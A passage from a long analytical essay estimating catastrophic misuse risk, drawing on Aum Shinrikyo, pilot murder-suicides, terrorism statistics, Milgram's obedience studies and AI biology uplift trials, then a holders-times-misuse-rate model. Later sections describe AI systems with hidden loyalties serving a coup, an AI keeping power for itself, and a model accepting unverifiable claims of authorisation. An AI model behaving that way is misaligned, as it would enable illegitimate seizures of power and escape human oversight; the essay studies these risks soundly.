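| Kill a large part of humanity | RISE, a student group in Chicago | Recruits reported it in 1972, and nobody died |
| Destroy civilisation | Ted Kaczynski | 3 deaths |
| Provoke a final war | Aum Shinrikyo | At least 27 deaths |
| Cause human extinction | Gaia Liberation Front | A manifesto |
| Cause human extinction | Guy Bartkus | One bombing, which killed only him |

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) stated that no violent group or individual had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. Bartkus came close in May 2025. A website linked to him called for an end to all life, but he targeted a single building, bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injuring four people.

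Lists like these miss anyone who kept quiet. The philosopher Simon Knutsson made this objection to a survey Torres published in 2018, which covered only people who had expressed a wish to kill everyone. The true number could be much higher, although manifestos are easy to write and many of those on the list may never have meant it. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, thinks the search for would-be destroyers is misdirected because most of the danger comes from "agents of doom", the powerful militaries and companies that create it without wanting a catastrophe. This is a reasonable point about total risk, but it concerns recklessness rather than misuse.

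### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher with very poor sight, founded Aum in 1984. He mixed Buddhism, Hinduism and Christianity with the prophecies of Nostradamus. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, he taught that death could elevate a person's spirit, which made killing a virtue. He also preached that the world was about to end and that only his followers would survive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, he predicted that the United States would start a third world war with Japan and that the world would then end, either in 1996 or between 1999 and 2003. CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* recounts that Asahara hoped to provoke a nuclear Armageddon himself.

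The cult had about 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere. Some estimates of its wealth reach $1.5 billion. The money came from donations, yoga classes, restaurants, electronics businesses, members' estates and payments to drink Asahara's bathwater. He recruited doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's best universities. According to Kyle Olson's 1999 article *Aum Shinrikyo*, Oleg Lobov, the chairman of Russia's national security council, was the cult's senior partner in a joint university there. Aum bought a Russian military helicopter, sent a team to Zaire to look for Ebola, and tried to find a machine that caused earthquakes.

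The cult's biological weapons did not work. From 1990 it attempted at least nine attacks with them, and nobody is known to have died in any. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a team that interviewed former members, described one who fell into a vat of what should have been botulinum toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of poisoning (CNAS (2011)).

Aum then turned to chemical weapons and succeeded in making sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 it attacked a neighbourhood in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. That attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). Older accounts give 12 or 13 deaths because some victims died of their injuries years later.

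Japanese courts found that Asahara ordered the Tokyo attack to disrupt a police raid he knew was coming. So the cult's worst crime was at least partly an attempt to protect itself, even though its leader dreamed of world war. The police raided its headquarters two days later anyway. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018. About 1,600 people still belong to successor groups, and the largest was gaining more than 100 new members a year around 2020, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* by PSIA, Japan's domestic intelligence agency.

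Aum killed relatively few people for the money it spent. A month after the Tokyo attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb and very little help or money. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation but still could not make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties. He infers that making such a weapon is considerably harder than many people had assumed.

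But Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not deter the cult, and Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this". The police also gave it time to keep trying. They failed to connect Aum with the 1989 murder of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who opposed the cult, and his wife and baby son. Later they had evidence that it was producing chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas, as Lawfare notes in a discussion of Danzig's study. With a few more years, Aum might have fixed some of its mistakes, but building a weapon that could kill a large share of humanity would have been much harder.

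Many officials expected more attacks like the one in Tokyo. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, quotes American senators and security specialists who thought the world had entered a new era. In July 1995 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator said that such attacks were likely to happen again and again. A few sceptics, including the political scientist David Rapoport, thought this was wildly wrong and that governments should keep worrying about guns and bombs. The sceptics have mostly been right. Islamic State used chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, but no non-state group has carried out a nerve-agent attack on the scale of Tokyo since 1995.

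### Smaller plots, and a skilled insider

RISE was much weaker than Aum but had a larger aim. Its founders, two students aged 18 and 19, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of their own. They grew some bacteria and scaled the plan down to the area around Chicago, but then two recruits reported them to the FBI. Each recruit to a plot like this adds labour but may also report it.

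Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh carried out the largest biological attack in American history in 1984, infecting 751 people in Oregon with salmonella but killing no one. The attackers wanted residents to be too ill to vote in a local election, so the case provides very little evidence about people who want mass death.

The anthrax letters of 2001 involved far more skill. Someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for the US Army for decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* calls this the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen. It also treats Ivins's guilt as settled, but a 2011 review by the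 National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

If the FBI was right, Ivins had advantages that Aum lacked, including training, a legitimate laboratory and a proven pathogen. Background checks had not kept him out of the laboratory. But some of the letters told the reader to take antibiotics, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. The FBI thought he hoped to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on.

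### Pilots who crashed their own aircraft

Airline pilots offer something that terrorism doesn't, which is a large and countable group of screened people who each have the power to kill hundreds. Between 1980 and 2024, official inquiries blamed a pilot's deliberate act for four fatal airliner crashes:

- Japan Airlines 350 in 1982 (24 deaths)
- Royal Air Maroc 630 in 1994 (44)
- LAM Mozambique 470 in 2013 (33)
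- Germanwings 9525 in 2015 (150)

American investigators also blamed pilots for the crashes of SilkAir 185 in 1997 and EgyptAir 990 in 1999, but Indonesian and Egyptian authorities did not agree. Many experts suspect that pilots were also responsible for the loss of Malaysia Airlines 370, which vanished in 2014, and China Eastern 5735, which crashed in 2022. That makes at most eight cases, unless others have gone unnoticed.

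The world has more than 300,000 airline pilots now and had far fewer in 1980. If the average was about 200,000, the 45 years contain 9 million pilot-years, and the rate is between

4 ÷ 9,000,000 = 1 in 2.3 million a year and 8 ÷ 9,000,000 = 1 in 1.1 million a year.

With so few cases, random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 600,000. This is low, given that despair is not unusual among pilots. In an anonymous survey that Alexander Wu and colleagues published in 2016, 4% of about 1,800 airline pilots reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks.

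Ten holders of a deflection system would be a larger danger than asteroids at any rate above 1 in 120 million a year. The pilot rate is still roughly 50 to 100 times that threshold.

The pilot rate probably overstates the danger from planetary-scale weapons in one way. Most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die, and the passengers happened to be on board. Crashing a plane they were already flying took minutes and left their families alive. Someone who wanted to kill a large share of humanity would have to hold on to that wish for much longer and accept the deaths of everyone they loved.

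In other ways, the rate may be too low. A second pilot is nearly always in the cockpit, and in both the Mozambican and German cases the pilot acted after a colleague had stepped out. A lone holder of the technology would have more opportunity. Airlines also test applicants, and hardly anyone becomes an airline pilot in order to crash. People who want mass death might seek out a planetary-scale capability to cause it, just as four of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 trained as pilots to carry out the attacks.

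### What the sizes of past attacks predict

Most deadly terrorist attacks kill one or two people, while a very few kill hundreds. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than a bell curve would allow. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next largest attack before 2008.

Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard asked in 2013 whether an attack that size was a freak. They studied more than 13,000 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and found that those with at least ten deaths roughly followed a power law:

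*P*(at least *x* deaths) = (*x*/10)^(−1.4).

An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. Roughly 1,000 attacks in those 40 years killed ten or more people. The expected number that killed at least 2,749, the toll Clauset and Woodard used for New York, is 1,000 × 274.9^(−1.4), or about 0.4, which gives roughly a one in three chance of at least one such attack. Using several curves, they put the chance at 11–35%, so the attack was unusual but not extremely improbable.

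It is tempting to carry the curve on to 1.5 billion deaths, Sagan and Ostro's figure for a global catastrophe. With 25 attacks a year that kill ten or more, the answer is about 1 in 11 billion a year, far below the risk from asteroids. But a small change in the exponent makes an enormous difference:

| Exponent | Chance per year of an attack killing 1.5 billion |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 74 billion |
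| 1.4 | 1 in 11 billion |
| 1.3 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 1.0 | 1 in 6 million |

The first three exponents are within the uncertainty that Clauset and Woodard reported. The fourth is below that range, but deadlier weapons could plausibly push the exponent that low. At that value, terrorism would be about twice as dangerous as kilometre-size asteroids.

The more basic problem is that 1.5 billion deaths is 500,000 times the toll of the largest attack on record. Nearly all the data come from guns and explosives, which cannot kill a billion people in one attack, so the curve for those weapons must drop to zero somewhere. A contagious disease could behave completely differently because its toll depends on how it spreads, which past bombings provide no evidence about.

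### Whether terrorists could destroy humanity

Without a usable curve, researchers have to reason about particular routes to catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or the collapse of civilisation is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They argue that a handful of the world's 8 billion people will almost certainly want to end the world out of despair, delusion or private belief, but that one person can hardly do it with today's technology. A group needs a shared ideology, and they find only three that might motivate one: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism.

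They think engineered pathogens are the only existing weapons with which terrorists could plausibly threaten humanity by themselves, because a disease spreads without further help. Experts disagree about how close anyone outside government is to making one. A stolen nuclear bomb could destroy a city, but terrorists could not plausibly collect enough bombs to end civilisation.

The indirect route is to make states do the killing, for example by convincing one nuclear power that another has attacked it. This has some historical support. The assassination in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, after which India and Pakistan, already hostile and armed, fought for four days. However, deliberately starting a particular war is much harder. Asahara wanted one between the United States and Japan, but his attacks led to his arrest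 and not to a war. Kallenborn and Ackerman also call this route unreliable, because each leader in the chain has to react as the terrorists expect.

Terrorists could also sabotage a defence against another disaster. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an existential spoiler. It might take little skill, since a sympathiser inside a space agency could cause a catastrophe by delaying a deflection mission until it was too late. But this works only when a large asteroid is on its way. Pandemics are far more common, so they would give saboteurs more opportunities. Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider hijacking a deflection mission, which they think would need a well-placed insider and extraordinary knowledge of astrophysics.

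The last route is systemic harm, in which a large attack might distract governments from other dangers or provoke a reckless response. This harm is accidental, so it isn't misuse.

Kallenborn and Ackerman give their credence as "extremely low", without a number. The number matters for a comparison with asteroids, because most people would call a chance of 1 in 10,000 per century extremely low, and that is still 12 times the chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide.

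### Whether intent and competence rarely meet

The record since 1970 gives some support to the idea that people who want mass death are bad at causing it. Only two groups, RISE and Aum, are known to have worked on weapons meant to kill a large part of humanity or start a war that would. That is about one group every 28 years, and neither came close to succeeding. The anthrax mailer had the skill but apparently did not want mass death. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02% of terrorist attacks.

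The pattern also has plausible explanations. Difficult science takes years of steady work with colleagues, who may notice a murderous obsession. A secret group cannot ask outside experts what it is doing wrong. Secrecy and strict hierarchy sometimes prevented Aum from using materials it could easily have obtained.

Some skilled people join violent causes or kill on their own. Aum recruited scientists easily. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about 44% of violent Islamists whose degree subject they could trace had studied engineering, a far higher share than in the general population. Harold Shipman murdered about 250 patients while practising medicine in England for more than twenty years. None of these people is known to have wanted everyone dead, but these cases make it hard to believe that education or professional discipline filters out killers.

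Few people would have both the desire to kill without limit and the skill to do it, even if the two traits were unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 10 million has the desire, which is 800 people worldwide. If 1 person in 100,000 has the skill, the expected number with both is 800 ÷ 100,000, or 0.008. If new tools brought the task within reach of 1 person in 100, the expected number would rise to 8, even if the number of people with the desire stayed the same.

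## Experiments on obedience and on what tools add to one person's reach

A ruler who wants to kill many people needs staff who will carry out the order, and someone acting alone needs something to replace them. Psychologists have studied obedience to harmful orders since the 1960s. Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI can give untrained people some of the skills of a laboratory team.

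### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited men for what he told them was a study of memory. Each volunteer played the teacher, and an actor in the next room played the learner. For every wrong answer, the volunteer had to give the learner what looked like an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." In the version Milgram published first, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists he asked to predict the result of a similar version expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

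The 65% is famous, but Milgram ran more than twenty versions and the results varied enormously. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. A few of the versions show the range:

| Version | Volunteers who went to the maximum |
|---|---|
| Volunteer does a minor job while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
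| Learner is in the next room | 26 of 40 |
| Volunteer must hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 1 in 5 |
| Two other "teachers" (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

Haslam and colleagues identified eight features that affected obedience. People obeyed more when the experimenter was nearby, firm, consistent and seemingly legitimate, and when the victim was a distant stranger whom they harmed only indirectly. They obeyed less when others in the room refused. A crew steering an asteroid would tend to obey more because the victims would be millions of kilometres away and each technician would do only a small part of the work, but less because the crew would have years to talk to each other and the ruler would rarely be in the room.

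Ethics committees would not allow the full experiment today. In 2009 Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to be let out. He stopped there because 79% of the men who passed that point in Milgram's version had gone on to the end. Burger told his volunteers three times that they could leave and keep their payment, but 28 of 40 (70%) were still ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's version. A gap that size could easily be chance. If 79% of those 28 would also have gone on to the end, about 55% of all Burger's volunteers would have given the maximum shock.

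It is less certain that all these people thought they were hurting someone. When Milgram sent his volunteers a questionnaire afterwards, only 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Another 24% had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real.

### Whether people obey blindly or because they believe

Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that people commit cruelty for an authority when they identify with it and it persuades them that the cruelty is virtuous. On this view, Milgram's volunteers continued because they thought they were helping science. Haslam and Reicher disagree with Milgram, who thought that people who accept an authority stop feeling responsible for what they do.

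The set phrases support this explanation. Only one of them, "You have no other choice", is plainly an order, and nobody in Burger's study continued after hearing it. Historical evidence also fits. *Shock Treatment*, which reports a restaging of Milgram's study, cites research showing that officials like Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, knew what they were doing, believed in it and used considerable initiative. Eichmann had once been seen as the model of an unthinking bureaucrat.

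Direct tests have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) gave people an online version of Milgram's task, telling some that it would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. The researchers expected people to persist longer for neuroscience because it sounds more like real science. People did so in two studies but not in a third.

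### Sagan's deceived crew

The disagreement matters for Carl Sagan's thought experiment about a crew tricked into believing that they are saving the Earth. If Haslam and Reicher are right, deceiving the crew would work better than threatening them, because people work hard for a cause they believe in. But Milgram's percentages are the wrong evidence for this case. His volunteers could hear the learner protesting and had to decide whether to go on. Sagan's crew would not know that they were harming anyone, so the outcome would depend on whether they kept believing the lie.

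Two hospital experiments are closer to that situation. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to obey. The difference is large, though both samples are small. A space agency's engineers would be more like the 1977 nurses, since they would understand orbits and could consult colleagues. To maintain the deception, the state would have to isolate them or falsify their data.

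There are other reasons not to apply Milgram's results directly. His sessions lasted about an hour, and the supposed victim was one stranger. An order that would also kill the crew's own children is very different, and Hitler's officials sabotaged his order to destroy Germany partly for that reason. On the other hand, armed forces choose who operates their weapons and can remove people who question orders. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American officer training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

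The number of people involved matters as much as how obedient each one is. If an operation needs *n* people and each independently obeys with probability *p*, the chance that they all obey is *pⁿ*. Ten people would all obey only about 1% of the time if *p* were Milgram's 65%, and 60% of the time if *p* were 95%. These figures are only illustrative, because members of a real crew influence each other and a ruler can replace someone who refuses. But a plan that needs two willing people is far more likely to go ahead than one that needs two hundred.

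### Surveys on the use of nuclear weapons

Political scientists have also asked whether the public would object if a leader ordered mass killing. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey experiment in which Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria. About a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one when both were equally likely to destroy the site, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons.

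A later experiment, reported in Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, raised the number of deaths. It was meant to recreate Harry Truman's choice in 1945 without mentioning Japan. Respondents read a mock news story in which Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number that died at Pearl Harbor, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The United States invades, and the president must choose between marching on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on Iran's second-largest city. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill 2 million, 48% still preferred it, and about 60% said they would approve if the president used it.

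Sagan and Valentino infer that public opinion is unlikely to constrain a president much during a war. That seems reasonable, but the respondents heard only part of the debate a real crisis would produce. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the military chiefs in the story gave no opinion, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a strike. The answers also depend on the story and on who reads it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that vary the Iran story. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war, and warns against assuming that leaders will behave predictably or avoid using them in a deep crisis.

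The surveys are weak evidence about how people would use a planetary-scale capability. Two million deaths is one person in 4,000 worldwide. The respondents were also weighing foreign civilians against their own soldiers, rather than choosing a disaster that might kill their own families. Their answers are more relevant to someone like Castro in 1962, who accepted enormous losses for a cause, than to someone who wants everyone dead.

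### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who lack a skill, randomly give some of them a tool, and ask everyone to complete the same task. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills. They then divide the success rate with the tool by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the tool made no difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that trials don't always find.

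*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of the early studies that asked people to write answers or plans, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by RAND. Neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone.

By early 2025, however, an AI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Researchers then set out to test whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account by one of them.

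### AI assistance in a real laboratory

The resulting trial is the largest of its kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, access to a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the main stages of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

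Success meant completing three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial was designed for much higher success rates. Forecasters surveyed beforehand expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

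Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that the AI group was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

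AI made a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Beginners with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

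| Trial | People | Success without AI | Success with AI | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task (model estimate) | 153 | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | About 5% | Over 17% | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of success rates is about 3.5. The study was also smaller than its 57 participants suggest, because only ten answered all the written questions and the other 47 typically did one programming task each. Even so, the whole interval is well above 1. The AI models often did better alone than the beginners using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

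### Why the laboratory result was weak

The obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on practical skill learned by doing, which researchers call tacit knowledge. Chan and colleagues accept this and describe physical execution as a substantial barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity specialists are relying too heavily on that barrier. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that also took part in the computer study.

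A reanalysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), supports part of their case. It draws on the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the hardest tasks. The original analysis had implied that 56 people in the AI group planned this task correctly and that 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI. If only those 29 are counted, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%.

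This matters because developers can fix bad advice more easily than poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they identified, so they expect a new trial to find a larger effect. That expectation is reasonable but untested. People who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the 41% might not apply to everyone else.

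Developers' assessments of newer models point the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons to someone with basic technical training. The card calls this a cautious judgement that is hard to make with full confidence. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In another exercise, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned a defence against a crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialist biologists from those of generalists. With five teams and no group working without AI, the result only hints that AI narrows the gap between specialists and generalists.

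Trials take so long that newer models have replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, and says it is unclear whether such trials overstate or understate the models' real-world effect. The volunteers had a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, while Aum Shinrikyo spent years on its weapons.

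GovAI also calls for work on trials with experts. This is an important gap, because the people closest to being able to cause a catastrophe are not beginners. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information, while organised groups can combine it with the skills and equipment they already have. Insiders can bypass some of the checks that would stop an outsider.

### Whether AI could replace a ruler's staff

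A head of state has a different problem, which is that soldiers and officials may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power. Even a dictator now depends on people to fight, run the government and keep order, and some plans fail because those people won't cooperate. If AI systems could do the same work, one person might need hardly anyone's consent. They describe three routes:

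- A leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people then come to rely on.
- A few people get exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

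The argument is that AI reduces the *n* in *pⁿ*, but it may not if the AI can refuse too. In its written principles, Anthropic asks its Claude models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as soldiers and officials sometimes have. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of its recent models. A ruler with a cover story like the one Sagan imagined could exploit that weakness. Copies of one model also tend to make the same decision, so a thousand of them would provide much less protection than a thousand people who each had to be persuaded. A ruler who controlled the model's training could also remove its refusals.

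Another reply, from a commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, is that the plotter must trust the AI to hand power back after the coup. A person who has removed the human staff can't easily use humans to control the AI. This gives a sensible plotter good reason to hesitate, but it would matter less to someone who wanted destruction rather than power. If the AI kept power for itself, the danger would no longer come from one person.

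A ruler would also need people for physical work, such as loading rockets or guarding a palace, until capable robots were common. Davidson and colleagues also propose sharing powerful AI among several organisations so that nobody has a monopoly. That would make a coup harder, but if the AI could help design weapons of mass destruction, sharing it would give more people that ability.

Most people who seize power want someone left to rule over, and they also need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine what might happen once machines do that work. In one story, robotics companies are fighting governments, and one company secretly makes a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff. After a government attacks another company, the company with the weapon releases it and tries to bargain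 with the vaccine, but this fails and most people die. They present these stories as possibilities and assign them no probabilities. Still, the stories show how AI could raise the misuse rate, as well as the number of people able to act, by removing a practical reason for restraint.

### What the experiments say about holders and misuse rates

A ruler counts as a holder only if the ruler's decision is enough to set the capability in motion. Obedience experiments therefore mainly help estimate *E*, the number of holders, because they bear on how many leaders could count on their staff to obey. They suggest that people disobey often enough to stop some orders, but too unreliably for disobedience to be a safeguard.

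Uplift trials also help estimate *E*, but for private individuals. In the earlier illustration, the expected number of people who both wanted mass death and had the skill to cause it was 0.008. Multiplying the number of skilled people by 1.42, the estimate for a typical laboratory task, raises this only to 0.011. But a real project has many stages. If ten separate stages each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become 33 times as likely to succeed, and the expected number would be about 0.27. No trial has followed people through a complete project, so nobody knows which calculation is closer to the truth.

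The misuse rate, *P*, is much harder to study. Nuclear surveys offer a little evidence about it, since they suggest that public disapproval would do little to restrain a leader at war. Neither Milgram's volunteers nor the beginners in the laboratory wanted to kill, and no ethical experiment could give a real weapon to someone who did.

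## Models that multiply the number of holders by the chance each one acts

The risk depends on both the number of holders, *E*, and the misuse rate, *P*. In 2018 John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, published a formula for a civilisation's expected lifespan given *E* and *P*. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) restates the formula and applies it to people who might engineer a plague.

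### Sotos's formula

The chance that one holder gets through a year without misusing the capability is 1 − *P*. If *E* holders act independently, the chance that none of them misuses it for *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

The median survival time is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half:

*y* = ln 0.5 ÷ (*E* × ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.7 ÷ (*EP*).

The short form works because ln(1 − *P*) is close to −*P* when *P* is small. Even at *P* = 10%, the error is about 5%. Doubling either the number of holders or the misuse rate halves the median.

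Sotos considers human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, which he defines as a loss of technology so deep that people could no longer signal to other stars. For catastrophes that most people would survive, the formula gives the median wait until the first one.

Sotos counts two people who could each start a nuclear catastrophe, presumably the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two holders, the median time to catastrophe is at least 1,000 years only if *P* is no more than 0.7 ÷ 2,000, or 0.00035 a year. The nuclear record is far too short to show that *P* is that low. If only the years with very large arsenals count, the record is consistent with a rate of up to 2.2% a year, and if each holder acted at that rate, the median would be about 16 years.

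For engineered plagues, nobody knows how many holders there are, or whether any exist. Sotos tries two ways of counting them. The first is by expertise, which gives about 180,000 people who wrote five or more scientific articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. The second is by wealth, since an attacker might have to hire the experts. He assumes each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation.

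| Who counts as a holder | *E* | Median survival at *P* = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| People and families with $50 billion | About 24 | 29,000 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | 3,000 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 250 years |
| Authors of five or more genetics articles | 180,000 | About 4 years |

The medians differ by a factor of 7,500, although every row uses the same misuse rate. The four-year figure therefore depends mostly on who counts as a holder.

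The one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption, and Sotos thinks it is probably too low. It is close to the rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash their aircraft, which takes far less work and resolve than misusing the technology.

The years since 2015 provide a weak test of the bottom row. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a collapse, the probability of getting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026 without one would have been about 14%. That counts against the row but isn't low enough to rule it out. The most likely explanation for the lack of a collapse is that hardly any of these authors could have caused one.

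### The misuse rate that would match asteroids

The formula can also be used to find the misuse rate that would equal a known natural risk. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide at 1 in 5,000 in an average century, the same figure NASA used in 1992. To equal that risk, *EP* has to be 2 in a million per year. If there were nine holders, one for each nuclear-armed state, each could misuse the capability no more than once in 4.5 million years of holding it.

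Surveys have since lowered the estimated asteroid risk for the coming century to about 1 in 120,000, which cuts the permitted misuse rate to 1 in 108 million. Newberry adds that comets may pose about as much risk as the undiscovered asteroids. Including them would double the natural risk and raise the permitted rate to 1 in 54 million.

| Natural risk to match | Chance per century | *EP* per year | *P* with nine holders | Years without misuse needed to show it |
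|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, average century | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 4.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Asteroids and comets, coming century | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 54 million | 18 million |
| Asteroids, coming century | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 108 million | 36 million |

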